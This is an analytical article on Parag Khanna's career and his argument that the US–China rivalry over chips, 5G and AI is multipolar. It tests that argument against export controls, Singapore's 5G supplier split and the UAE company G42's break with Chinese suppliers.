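# Parag Khanna on US–China technology rivalry and multipolar competition in AI

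## Who is Parag Khanna, and what does he mean by a multipolar world?

Parag Khanna is an Indian-born writer on geopolitics who works from Singapore. He has published seven books, mostly on world order and migration, and he runs AlphaGeo, a company that sells AI-based analysis of places to investors and governments. Since 2008 he has argued that no country can lead the world alone and that the United States and China cannot divide it between them, because money, infrastructure and technology keep spreading more widely. His argument implies that most states will keep dealing with both powers as the two compete over chips, digital networks and artificial intelligence.

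Khanna thinks both the world and Asia are already multipolar, meaning that each has several centres of power and none can dominate the others. Many analysts instead describe the US–China contest as bipolar. In a bipolar order, two powers far outweigh the rest, and other states gather around them, as they did around Washington and Moscow in the Cold War.

### Training, posts and business interests

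Khanna earned two degrees at Georgetown University and a doctorate in international relations at the London School of Economics, completed in 2010 with a thesis on the World Economic Forum. By then he had spent a decade in and around American policy institutes. SEMI's *Parag Khanna*, a promotional biography from the chip industry's trade association, lists research posts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the Brookings Institution and the New America Foundation, and says he advised US special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007. He later advised the US National Intelligence Council on its long-range forecasts. According to the American Academy in Berlin, which hosted him in 2008 and 2009, he belonged to the foreign-policy advisory group of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Newspapers sometimes call him a former adviser to Obama, which suggests a larger role.

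From 2013 to 2018 Khanna was a senior research fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, and in 2016 he sat on a Singapore government committee on the future of the economy. The move changed his perspective, and in 2019, after books on global supply chains and American government, he published one about Asia as a whole. He also went further into business, and was running an advisory firm called FutureMap when Mable-Ann Chang interviewed him for *Parag Khanna on the Global Power that is Asia* (2019).

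Khanna founded his present company, AlphaGeo, in 2022 under the name Climate Alpha. It scales projections of heat, flood, fire and storm down to individual locations and adds data on population, markets and defences such as sea walls, so that clients can rank places. In a press release about its change of name, AlphaGeo (2024) listed asset managers, pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds among its customers. Khanna called the service "geographical arbitrage" in that release, meaning that investors profit by moving early to the places that will do well.

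Some of his interests are closely related to AI. *AlphaGeo*, a supplier profile by GRESB, which benchmarks property and infrastructure funds, lists Khazna Data Centres as one of the company's clients. According to S&P Global (2025), Khazna is the largest wholesale provider of data-centre space in the United Arab Emirates and has financial backing from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. When Khazna adopted AlphaGeo's software, Khanna praised the UAE as a "vital global data hub" in a press release that Mid-East.Info published as *Khazna Strengthens Climate Resilience Across Data Center Portfolio with AlphaGeo Integration*. He also sits on the UAE economy ministry's international advisory council and advises the investment firm Gulf Capital. SEMI's biography lists thirty governments to which he has provided expertise.

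Khanna sells analysis and advice to investors who gain when capital crosses borders freely, and to governments that want to hear they have options. That is a reason to discount his optimism about open markets, especially where he writes about the Gulf. But he held the core of this view fourteen years before he founded AlphaGeo, so it cannot have come from the company.

Parag Khanna's recent views are harder to establish than his earlier ones, which are documented in essays and transcripts from 2008 to 2024. Much of what he says about AI and chips is available only in event videos or short event summaries. His website lists eight talks between 12 October and 9 November 2026, all as videos, including one titled "Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, Geotechnology".

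### From three superpowers to a multipolar Asia

Khanna became known for *Waving Goodbye to Hegemony*, a January 2008 cover essay for the *New York Times Magazine* drawn from his first book, *The Second World*. He argued that America's unrivalled power had lasted through the 1990s at best, and that the country was now competing with two other superpowers, the European Union and China. They were competing for the loyalty of the "second world" or "swing states", his terms for the many countries, from Venezuela to Vietnam, that are part rich and part poor and that no superpower fully controls.

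This world had three poles, and China was the only one in Asia. Khanna dismissed India as decades behind China in development and ambition. He thought smaller Asian states were rallying towards Beijing instead of balancing against it. The essay opened with an imagined 2016 in which China had absorbed Taiwan, which did not happen. That error matters for a writer on technology because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

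He was more perceptive about technology. At a talk in April 2008, published by the Carnegie Council as *The Second World* (2008), a questioner raised the idea that America could still lead through the appeal of its culture. Khanna answered that countries can modernise without becoming Western, and that the Chinese government would adopt the internet and censor it where it wished. Much of his later argument rests on the same view, that adopting a foreign technology does not mean adopting the politics of the country that invented it.

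In *Connectography* (2016), Khanna shifted his account of the contest from territory to supply chains. The publisher's summary describes a new arms race to connect to the most markets, with China in the lead. Khanna compares this to a tug-of-war in which both sides pull on the same rope and fall if it snaps. In an essay of the same year, *From War to Tug-of-War*, he wrote that China owed its superpower status to its place at the centre of the world's manufacturing and electronics supply chains, and little of it to the size of its arsenal. As evidence that the rope would hold, he cited Walmart, which bought 70 per cent of its merchandise from China, and Apple, where investors' hopes depended on Chinese growth.

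Khanna partly acknowledged a problem with that argument a year later. In the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Thucydides Trap or Tug of War* (2017), he observed that each power wants to avoid depending too heavily on foreign capital or technology. If both succeed, the economic ties between them will weaken. Khanna treated self-reliance as another move in the tug of war, but it could equally be a way of leaving it.

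By the time he published *The Future Is Asian* (2019), Khanna saw Asia as having several poles. In a Carnegie Council talk, transcribed as *The Future is Asian, with Parag Khanna* (2019), he said that the biggest story in the world was "the Asianization of Asia", and that China's rise was only a part of it. He borrowed the idea of a system from international relations theory, where it means a set of countries that have more to do with one another than with anyone else. He argued that Asia, which for him runs from Saudi Arabia to Japan, was a loose system before European colonisation. In the thirty years since the Cold War it has become a system again, through trade in energy, food and manufactured goods and through migration from young countries to ageing ones.

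China's growth came in the middle of Asia's. Japan grew first and inspired South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Those economies then became some of the largest investors in China, and all of them, including China, now invest in South and Southeast Asia. By Khanna's figures for 2019, China had a third of Asia's people and half of its output. He calculated that if South and Southeast Asia together grew at 5 per cent a year, they would reach the current size of China's economy in under ten years.

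An audience member took this to mean that India would soon draw level with China. Khanna corrected him, saying that China would be much larger by then, that the figure covered a dozen or so countries, and that India might never manage a comparable rise. The exchange exposes a weakness in Khanna's argument, because a dozen economies together make a large market but have no common government, army or technology policy. Together they also do not meet his 2008 definition of a superpower as an entity that affects decisions all over the world.

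However, his claim that Asia is multipolar requires only that China's neighbours be able to refuse China. *Don't be distracted by China*, an excerpt from the book in the *South China Morning Post*, argues that most Asians would no more accept a "China-led Asia" than Europeans would a "US-led West". One of his examples in New York was Malaysia's decision to cancel a Chinese-built railway. Two months later Malaysia revived the project at about two-thirds of the original price, which fits his picture of hard bargaining better than the cancellation did. He ranks the region's powers as China, Japan, India and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and told Chang that ASEAN is in some ways more important than India.

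### How his terms fit together

In Khanna's theory, multi-alignment means that a state keeps useful ties with rival powers at once instead of joining one side. His 2008 example was a country that takes political support from the United States, investment from Europe and weapons from China.

Khanna uses the term "geopolitical marketplace" for a world in which states shop among many powers for the best deal. He means the market comparison fairly literally. A buyer with only one seller has to take what is on offer, but when there are several, he told the Carnegie Council in 2008, "the consumer has the power", and the great powers have to compete.

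Khanna explains the growing number of sellers with the idea of entropy, a word he takes from physics, where it stands for disorder. In *The Coming Entropy Of Our World Order*, his 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he uses it to mean the spread of military, financial and technological power to ever more states, companies and other actors. He insists that this is different from anarchy, since the new actors can still deal with one another. States speed up the process when they launch another country's satellites, build its 5G network or train its scientists. Each deal makes the buyer more capable, and some buyers later become sellers.

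In Khanna's theory, entropy creates the marketplace and multi-alignment is how states act in it. The theory is coherent, but evidence that countries deal with both the United States and China doesn't establish that the world has more than two poles. States can also play rivals against each other when there are only two. Egypt and India both took aid from Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, a period historians still call bipolar. To show that the world is multipolar, Khanna needs third suppliers whose goods are good enough to choose. He may not mind the distinction much, since in 2008 he told his audience that labels such as unipolar and multipolar were "more or less nonsensical" and that the fluidity underneath them mattered more.

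### The technology rivalry in brief

Whether a country can choose between suppliers also depends on what it is buying, and an AI service combines several layers of products, known as the AI stack. Energy and chips are at the bottom. Data centres house the chips and use them to provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The models are the next layer, and the applications people use run on them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations also includes talent and calls the AI world "currently bipolar". By his figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Middle powers such as South Korea and the UAE, which have real influence but are not superpowers, hope to gain an edge in at least one layer.

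The first big fight of the present rivalry was over telephone networks. Huawei, a Chinese company, became a leading maker of equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. American officials warned that Chinese law could force the company to help Beijing spy on or disrupt the networks it built, which Huawei denied. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. In May 2019 Washington restricted American sales to the company, and in 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Khanna rejected the idea that Asian countries had to choose between Huawei and its American competitor Cisco. For 5G radio equipment, they did have other choices, mainly Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

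Advanced chips are a harder case for Khanna, because export controls came to cover most of the Asian suppliers he expected to replace American ones. In his 2019 Carnegie talk he predicted that if Washington imposed politically motivated export controls, Asian buyers would stop relying on Intel and Qualcomm and get their semiconductors from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred unlicensed sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The rules also applied to AI chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those from Taiwan's TSMC, the leading manufacturer. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other key makers of chip machinery, introduced their own controls in 2023.

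Washington has changed the rules repeatedly since. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, built slower versions for China that stayed under the 2022 limits, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to cover them. In December 2024 it also restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was a plan to sort countries into tiers and cap the number of chips most of them could buy. This would have let the United States, as a seller, limit what countries could buy in the marketplace Khanna describes. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025.

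The Trump administration then began to loosen the controls on chip sales to China itself. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a less powerful chip, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 made such sales subject to case-by-case review, capped their volume, and continued to bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. As of that month the controls remained in force, but permission to sell some chips depended partly on paying the government.

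## Why does he reject the idea of a new Cold War over technology?

Khanna disagrees with the many analysts who treat the chip controls as the front line of a new Cold War between the United States and China. A cold war requires two camps, and he doesn't believe that Washington or Beijing can keep other countries in one, because too many suppliers now compete for those countries' business. He made this case at greatest length in his 2024 essay for *Noema*.

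Khanna starts with how concentrated power was after the Second World War, when the United States produced about half of the world's output and was the only proven nuclear power. By 2024 China had the largest economy at purchasing power parity, a measure that adjusts for local prices. Nearly twenty economies had reached a trillion dollars, and nine states had nuclear weapons. He credits much of this change to globalisation, which brought Western capital to Asian workers and Arab oil to Asian buyers. Countries such as China and India used the gains to strengthen themselves and had little interest in serving a Western-led order.

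Technology spreads this power further as states sell one another 5G networks and surveillance systems or train one another's scientists. Some buyers become sellers, so no supplier keeps a monopoly. Khanna adds that many of the buyers are former colonies and distrust any offer that would make them subordinate to either power, so they "actively play all sides in pursuit of their own best deal".

This argument is weakest where it moves from using a technology to supplying it. Training scientists abroad gives a country knowledge it can build on, while buying a 5G network gives it a service that depends on the seller's spare parts and software updates. Some buyers do become sellers. Huawei, for example, began in 1987 by reselling imported telephone switches. But China had an enormous home market and a government willing to spend for decades, and few other countries have both. A large economy doesn't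 guarantee success either, since Saudi Arabia's output is above a trillion dollars and it makes no advanced chips.

### Rivals on the same rope

Khanna prefers to describe the rivalry as a tug-of-war, an image from his book *Connectography*, rather than a Cold War. When he spoke to journalists in Singapore in June 2025, he described a contest with many more players. In the National Press Foundation's *Parag Khanna Transcript* (2025), he calls it "one big multi rope multiplayer game", with countries and companies all pulling at once. The ropes are markets and supply chains, and the teams compete for market share or for the steps in production that add the most value. In phones, for example, designing the processor is worth far more than assembling the handset.

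Countries try to move from low-value to high-value stages of production, and those that succeed displace a country above them. To see which countries might move up next, Khanna uses the Atlas of Economic Complexity, a research tool from Harvard and MIT that shows which new products are close to what a country already makes. Investment has to come before exports because it builds the factories. He told the journalists that any rational leader spends 95 per cent of the time thinking about how to move up. Such a leader has good reason to preserve economic ties with rivals as well as friends, because both provide money, parts and customers.

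As evidence, Khanna cited the poor record of people who declare globalisation dead. He counted five occasions in 25 years when people had done so: the attacks of September 2001, the financial crisis, Trump's first election and the Brexit vote, the pandemic, and the trade wars of 2025. He said that trade boomed after the 2001 attacks and rebounded after the financial crisis, and that by 2022 more people were crossing borders than in 2019.

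That record covers the total volume of exchange, but a technology cold war doesn't require the total to fall. Governments could block a few critical products while trade in everything else grew. Khanna came close to this point in a 2020 interview with The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, when he observed that the United States and China could trade less with each other while other pairs of countries traded more. He also said that China started the decoupling with a series of technology plans designed to replace imports. If he is right, one of the strongest competitors has spent years trying to depend less on foreign suppliers.

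Khanna's own remarks to the National Press Foundation show that the climb is also harder than the metaphor suggests. Many countries can take part, but few are close to winning the most valuable steps. He gave India's incentives for manufacturers three out of ten, blaming unclear rules and special interests, and said that no single ASEAN country could compete with China.

### A bet on blockchains

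Khanna's boldest answer to the idea of a two-power technology contest did away with national suppliers altogether. It came at the end of a public argument in late 2021 about who would shape the digital world. Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, opened the argument in October with an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarised his case that a handful of technology companies now hold a kind of sovereignty over cyberspace and compete with states for influence. He noted that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump on their own initiative, while Congress and the courts could do nothing.

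Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, replied in November that "the smart money would be on states over technology". The Boston Global Forum reprinted parts of his column as *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). Walt argued that companies depend on rules that governments write and enforce, and that Huawei suddenly ran short of chips because a government had blocked the sales.

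In *Great Protocol Politics*, published in *Foreign Policy* in December 2021, Khanna and the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan took a third view, arguing that the century belongs to the internet, and above all to networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum that no state or company controls. These networks run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement so that no single operator can rewrite it. Encryption lets people hold property on the network without asking a government to protect it, and "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, perform some of the functions of a court.

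Countries other than the United States and China hold about three-quarters of the world's people and produce over 60 per cent of its output. Khanna and Srinivasan expected many of them to build national data systems for domestic use and to rely on neutral blockchain networks for cross-border payments and contracts. They imagined this as a successor to the Non-Aligned Movement, the Cold War grouping of states that joined neither side. Khanna's theory needs suppliers other than the United States and China. Had the plan worked, these networks would have filled that gap, because nobody owns them and neither government could control them.

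Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, agreed with much of the essay but thought it too optimistic. In *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains*, he objected that semiconductors have to be made somewhere, and that states had so far controlled their distribution effectively. He also expected most people to choose convenience over independence and hold their cryptocurrency through a regulated company such as Coinbase, which a state can easily force to comply.

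Events have mostly supported Clifford. Khanna and Srinivasan cited El Salvador's adoption of Bitcoin as an early sign of the future, along with MiamiCoin and NYCCoin, two city-themed currencies they had helped fund. In January 2025 El Salvador's legislature stopped requiring businesses to accept Bitcoin, a change the International Monetary Fund had sought in return for a loan. MiamiCoin lost nearly all its value within two years.

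Blockchains have developed within the financial system that Khanna and Srinivasan expected them to bypass. In his *Noema* essay, Khanna still thought decentralised finance might eventually absorb traditional finance, and he cited the asset manager BlackRock's new cryptocurrency funds as a sign of progress. Tasca (2024) took such funds as evidence that crypto fits within existing power structures, though he also thought that a financial system beyond regulators' reach could erode the dollar's dominance. Since then, the clearest success has been the stablecoin, a token that holds a fixed price, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins have so far extended the dollar's reach, and an American law of July 2025 requires issuers to back them with dollars or similarly safe assets, such as short-term US government debt.

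Crypto may still weaken American power in another way. In Programmable Mutter's *What happens when economic coercion meets the bitcoin bros?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that the industry's influence within the Trump administration, combined with chaotic policymaking, gives other countries reason to pull away from the United States. The US government would then be damaging its own position, which is different from a neutral network making governments matter less.

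Bremmer has also revised his view. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he wrote in 2025 that technology companies had grown stronger but that governments had reasserted themselves through export bans, subsidies and blacklists. He now sees power concentrated at two poles, with a few companies greatly influencing policy in America and the party controlling the companies in China. Everyone else is caught between them. Of the three positions from 2021, Walt's has needed the least revision.

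### What makes a power, and what Washington should do

Khanna himself gave states a larger role three months after the blockchain essay. In a March 2022 interview, Analyse Asia's *Great Protocol Politics with Parag Khanna*, he described geopolitics, geoeconomics and geotechnology as the corners of a triangle. He said a great power has to be "fluent in all three of those languages", and that it must build capacity in each and find the links between its technological innovation, economic strength and military power.

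This is a sensible test, but it doesn't obviously favour a multipolar world. The United States and China have all three corners. The European Union has the economy but no common army or leading position in AI. Japan and South Korea have valuable technology but depend on Washington for their defence. India has size and an army but buys its advanced chips abroad. Khanna could correctly answer that a country can refuse a great power without being one, but that is a more modest claim than saying the world has many equal centres.

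His advice to Washington follows from the same outlook. In a short statement on his website, Khanna writes that American grand strategy "should aim to promote a multipolar Eurasia". He doesn't explain how there, but his 2020 interview with The Wire China offers some clues. He said China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of lending for foreign infrastructure, had provoked rival schemes from Japan, India, Europe and the United States within a few years. He argued that each attempt by Beijing to dominate produces a reaction that limits it. On that reasoning, the United States gains whenever Asian countries can borrow and buy from somewhere other than China, even if they don't become American allies.

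In the same interview he called several American policies "smart and long overdue", including bringing industry closer to home and building coalitions to compete with China in fields such as 5G. He accepts organised competition with China but objects to demanding that everyone else join in. But technology coalitions often work by exclusion. Washington, for example, asked Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chip machinery, which for the companies affected amounts to choosing a side.

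### The thin record on chips

Khanna writes often about supply chains but has published very little about semiconductors. One of his few clear statements about them is his 2019 prediction that Asian buyers would turn to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. In his interview with The Wire China, he discusses the "technology arms race" but never mentions chips, even though Washington was then cutting Huawei off from its chip suppliers. He advised poor Southeast Asian countries to buy from Huawei because it was "faster, better, cheaper", but didn't consider whether the company could keep delivering without those suppliers.

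In a May 2025 talk, Khanna argued that a war over Taiwan is becoming less likely because chipmaking is spreading to the United States, Europe, India and Japan, according to the host's summary in S2G Investments' *Geopolitical Flux and the Fragmented Global Economy*. He reasoned that as the world comes to depend less on the island, China has less reason to invade it and America has less reason to fight for it.

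The second half of that argument could support the opposite conclusion, because an invasion looks less risky if Beijing thinks Washington no longer needs Taiwan's factories enough to defend them. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the island's chip industry, so moving factories elsewhere would not remove the main motive. And building plants in more countries does not mean more companies control them. Taiwan's TSMC, already the industry's leader, is behind new factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

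In December 2025 Khanna gave a keynote in Singapore at a policy summit for executives and officials held by SEMI, the chip-industry association. There is no published transcript, but a two-sentence summary on his website, *Building a Resilient $5T Industry Through DataScience and AI-Powered Investment*, describes a talk on protecting the industry from climate risk, political fragmentation and supply shocks. The summary doesn't mention export controls. It recommends using AI-based location analysis to guide long-term investment, which is the service AlphaGeo sells.

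### Networks with hubs

The most serious challenge to Khanna's argument is that although the world is densely connected, connection does not spread power evenly. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) draws on research into large networks, which tend to develop hubs with far more links than other points. A bank gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use, so a big system gets bigger. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others.

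Farrell and Newman described two ways a state can exploit a network hub. The "panopticon effect" lets it gather information from whatever passes through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" lets it cut a rival off. Both require jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give orders to its operators. They compared financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies could both monitor the financial network and exclude others from it. Washington could monitor the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be cut off.

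They set their theory against an older liberal one that closely resembles Khanna's. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided dependence would shrink as gaps in the network filled in. Khanna similarly describes a web with "multiple spiders" in *Noema*. More recently, Liu and Root (2025) support this view in *The United States, China and the Dispersal of Power*. They think any single actor's ability to influence the links in global networks has greatly declined.

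Advanced chips fit Farrell and Newman's account well. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, the sanctions expert Edward Fishman says that to create a chokepoint, a country needs a near monopoly, not just a market lead, and its target must have no short-term substitute. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the AI chip market by his figures, and the Commerce Department can legally stop its exports.

China has chokepoints too, since it refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Farrell wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) that the United States was discovering what it is like to be on the receiving end of such pressure. This supports Khanna's view that neither giant can coerce the other without being hurt in return. It gives less support to his claim that the world is multipolar, because the United States and China control the strongest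 chokepoints in these examples.

### Would the dollar reply work for chips?

Khanna has answered this kind of objection in the case of the dollar. The more Washington uses the currency to impose sanctions, he argues, the more other countries look for ways around it, such as paying in Chinese renminbi or in digital currencies issued by central banks. He quotes Marco Rubio, then a senator, predicting that within five years the United States would no longer be able to sanction countries because so many would be trading in other currencies.

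Rubio made that forecast in 2023. Three years later, the dollar was still on one side of nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, according to Fishman's figures in the essay at Astrid. But a country can escape sanctions without replacing the dollar worldwide. Russia needs only enough renminbi to pay for its own imports, and China is willing to supply it. Khanna's reply is therefore stronger as an account of how countries escape sanctions than as a forecast of the dollar's decline.

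No published text or transcript shows Khanna making the same argument about advanced chips, so applying it to them is analysis, not his claim. The incentive he describes clearly exists. Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip (smaller numbers denote more advanced generations) in August 2023, less than a year after the first broad American controls (Taipei Times, 2025). Washington relaxed some restrictions in early 2026, yet Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains* reports that no Nvidia chips had reached China by the middle of May. Chinese officials had been urging companies to buy domestic chips instead. Much as Khanna would expect, a customer who has been cut off once may not come back. The controls don't fully explain the shift, though, since by his own account China was replacing imports before they began.

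The comparison fails to account for time. A bank can start accepting renminbi fairly quickly, and the money will work as well in five years as it does today. Making an advanced chip requires machines that took decades to develop and engineers who have learned from many failed batches. Chips also keep improving. The Taipei Times noted in March 2025 that China's older machines could make 7-nanometre chips only at a higher cost and could not make more advanced ones, and by the end of that year TSMC was mass-producing 2-nanometre chips. If AI keeps improving quickly, the controls may only need to delay China by a few years. A supporter of Khanna could reply that clever engineering gets more out of weaker chips, but the strength of that reply depends on how closely Chinese models can follow American ones.

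Chips also differ from currencies because the makers of an advanced chip mostly depend on one another, while dollars, euros and renminbi are alternatives that each give a buyer another way to pay. An American company designs the chip, a Taiwanese factory produces it with Dutch and Japanese machines, and a South Korean company often provides the memory. The work is spread across several countries, as Khanna says, but the buyer needs nearly all of them at once, so each additional country may add another government that can block the supply.

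China is large enough to try to build the whole chain for itself. Chile and Kenya are not, and would have to wait for China to succeed and then buy from it. Even if Khanna's reply proved right about chips in the long run, China would first become a second complete supplier. Most countries could then choose only between an American system and a Chinese one, though they would have more bargaining power than under a monopoly.

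## How does he think Asian states and middle powers deal with both technology powers?

Khanna expects most governments to avoid choosing a whole American or Chinese system. In *Rules of Disorder*, an interview with FARSIGHT, a Danish magazine about future trends, his main example of multi-alignment was Vietnam, which is friendly with China, America, Russia, Japan and India at the same time. He added Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and said all "the smart countries" behave this way.

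### How the strategy works

In scattered but consistent remarks, Khanna describes a geopolitical marketplace in which a government starts with what its country needs and looks for the best supplier of each thing. It might rank the United States first for naval patrols and China first for railways, and see no contradiction.

Khanna also wants buyers to learn from what they buy. For forty years China made foreign investors form joint ventures and hand over technology. In his 2021 essay *Asia in the Roaring Twenties*, he advises South and Southeast Asian countries to treat China the same way: "absorb, learn, copy, innovate, resist". A country that can make part of a product itself, or get it elsewhere, can credibly threaten to leave a bad deal.

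That threat works only if another supplier is willing to come. Khanna admits that some countries have none. He calls Laos and Cambodia "all but wholly owned subsidiaries of China", and says China dominates business in Myanmar because Western governments won't share the risk of investing there. Calling the multi-aligners "smart" gives them a little too much credit. Vietnam has a long coastline and about 100 million people, so foreign companies and navies seek it out. Laos is landlocked and has fewer than 8 million people, so it could have equally clever diplomats and still get only one offer.

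### Why former colonies distrust both powers

Khanna explains the appetite for this strategy mainly through history. He told FARSIGHT that 80 per cent of people have been through colonialism and the Cold War as "pawns", and that those who have had sovereignty for the shortest time guard it most closely. In the 2021 essay he applied this to both superpowers, arguing that China's neighbours welcome its money for run-down infrastructure but suspect its motives, and that America has lost goodwill by imposing sanctions and pushing allies into policies that hurt them. He wrote that the officials he met on dozens of visits to Beijing could not grasp this, and that Washington hadn't listened either.

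This history explains why governments want room to manoeuvre, but not how much of it they will give up for protection. The Philippines was an American colony until 1946 and is now a treaty ally that gives American forces access to its bases. In his essay, Khanna names Kuwait, Qatar and Mongolia among the small, exposed places that want more of America's presence. Such countries can worry more about a dangerous neighbour today than about past colonial rule. They are also the easiest customers for a protector to impose conditions on when it sells technology.

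### Coalitions for one subject at a time

States that avoid permanent camps still need to cooperate, and Khanna thinks they should do it in small groups rather than through universal institutions. He told FARSIGHT that no organisation governs anything worldwide "with teeth", and that if the World Trade Organization vanished, trade would stay well coordinated because countries have modelled their regional agreements on its rules. He sees international bodies as competing for each task, with regional ones handling most of them.

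He returned to the subject at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. In GZERO Media's *Why countries are picking their own alliances*, a short summary of a video interview, he describes alliances that expand and shrink with their members' interests. He says countries would "rather be in the tent" if it suits them, and that "everyone is hedging, everyone is diversifying". The summary on his website, GZERO Media's *Coalitions of the willing and the future of diplomacy*, lists rare earths and semiconductor supply chains as subjects for such groups.

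India shows the appeal of small groups. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with China and Russia. Neither membership commits it to the other members' views on other issues. A small group can also agree faster than 190 governments can.

But the freedom to leave makes a coalition less dependable. A company building a chip factory or a rare-earth refinery needs customers for ten or twenty years, and a partner that joined out of self-interest may leave when its interests change. Small coalitions also don't help countries that aren't invited to join. Khanna acknowledged a different problem in Munich, that coalitions can cause tension when a country's economic opportunities conflict with its political goals or values.

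### Singapore splits its 5G networks

Singapore's telephone networks are perhaps the best example of the strategy working. On 24 June 2020 the country's media and communications regulator gave final approval for two nationwide 5G networks. Singtel, the largest operator, chose Ericsson as its main equipment supplier, and a joint venture of StarHub and M1 chose Nokia. A newer company, TPG Telecom, received the remaining radio frequencies for local networks and chose Huawei.

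Some Western reports presented this as a victory for the American campaign against Huawei. Shashi Jayakumar and Manoj Harjani, writing in July 2020 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, offered a different explanation. The government had said the operators were free to choose their suppliers. Singtel had worked with Ericsson on 4G and, since 2017, on 5G, and M1 had run a 5G trial with Nokia in 2018, so Huawei may have been an unlikely choice from the start.

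The result gave Singapore some protection, because a fault, a security flaw or a sanction affecting one supplier would not bring down every network. Sanctions were a real danger, since Washington had moved the month before to cut Huawei off from the factories that made its chips. The regulator also wanted several companies developing equipment that would work together. Singapore avoided announcing a ban, and its other Chinese ties continued. Huawei had opened an AI laboratory there in 2019, and Alibaba ran a research centre with a local university.

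Several conditions made the split possible. Two strong suppliers were from outside the United States and China. 5G equipment follows common international standards, so customers on different networks can still call one another. Singapore also had several operators, so each could sign its own contract without the government taking a prominent role.

The example is still weaker than it looks, because both nationwide networks went to European suppliers and Huawei got the smallest share, which is close to what Washington wanted. If Jayakumar and Harjani are right about the old partnerships, the companies were mostly making ordinary commercial choices, and the balance between the powers was partly luck. Jayakumar and Harjani also expected the pressure to choose sides to grow and to spread to AI and cloud computing.

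### What G42 gave up for American chips

AI chips put the strategy under more strain, as G42's break with China shows. G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. In February 2026 G42's strategist Faheem Ahamed appeared with Khanna at an event summarised in Synapse's *Welcome to the new Middle Ages* (2026). The summary describes the UAE as "silently becoming a powerhouse" in Asian AI, but it doesn't record what Khanna said about the break. Khanna also has a business interest here, since G42 backs his client Khazna.

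G42 once bought technology from both the United States and China. Huawei supplied servers and other data-centre equipment, according to Fortune (2023), and American officials feared that G42 could pass advanced technology and Americans' genetic data to China. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had always handled data carefully. But in December 2023 he said "We cannot work with both sides" and announced that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware.

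G42 gave up investments as well as equipment. Lim reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024) that G42 had extensive links to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and to the Chinese genetics company BGI. G42 was selling its Chinese stakes in return for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia chips, according to Lim. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the deal because it pushed out Huawei.

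Washington was slow to approve chips for G42. Some Pentagon officials doubted that the company would ever fully separate from China, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). In October 2025 Washington cleared chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. While G42 waited, it pointed to its "gold-standard" security, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A month later, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi rival, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

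American supervision grew along with access. After a meeting with the UAE in March 2026, the State Department tied further chip sales to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also praised the controlled environment that G42 had built for American technology.

A July 2026 rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. To keep that status, the two companies must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The American companies on the approved list, including Microsoft and OpenAI, face no such deadline. A licence is still necessary for chips destined for a company headquartered in China, according to the law firm Covington's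 guide to the rule, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

Bloomberg reported that by September G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* harshly concluded that each concession had gained G42 "a permission with an expiry date on it".

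### Did the UAE choose a side?

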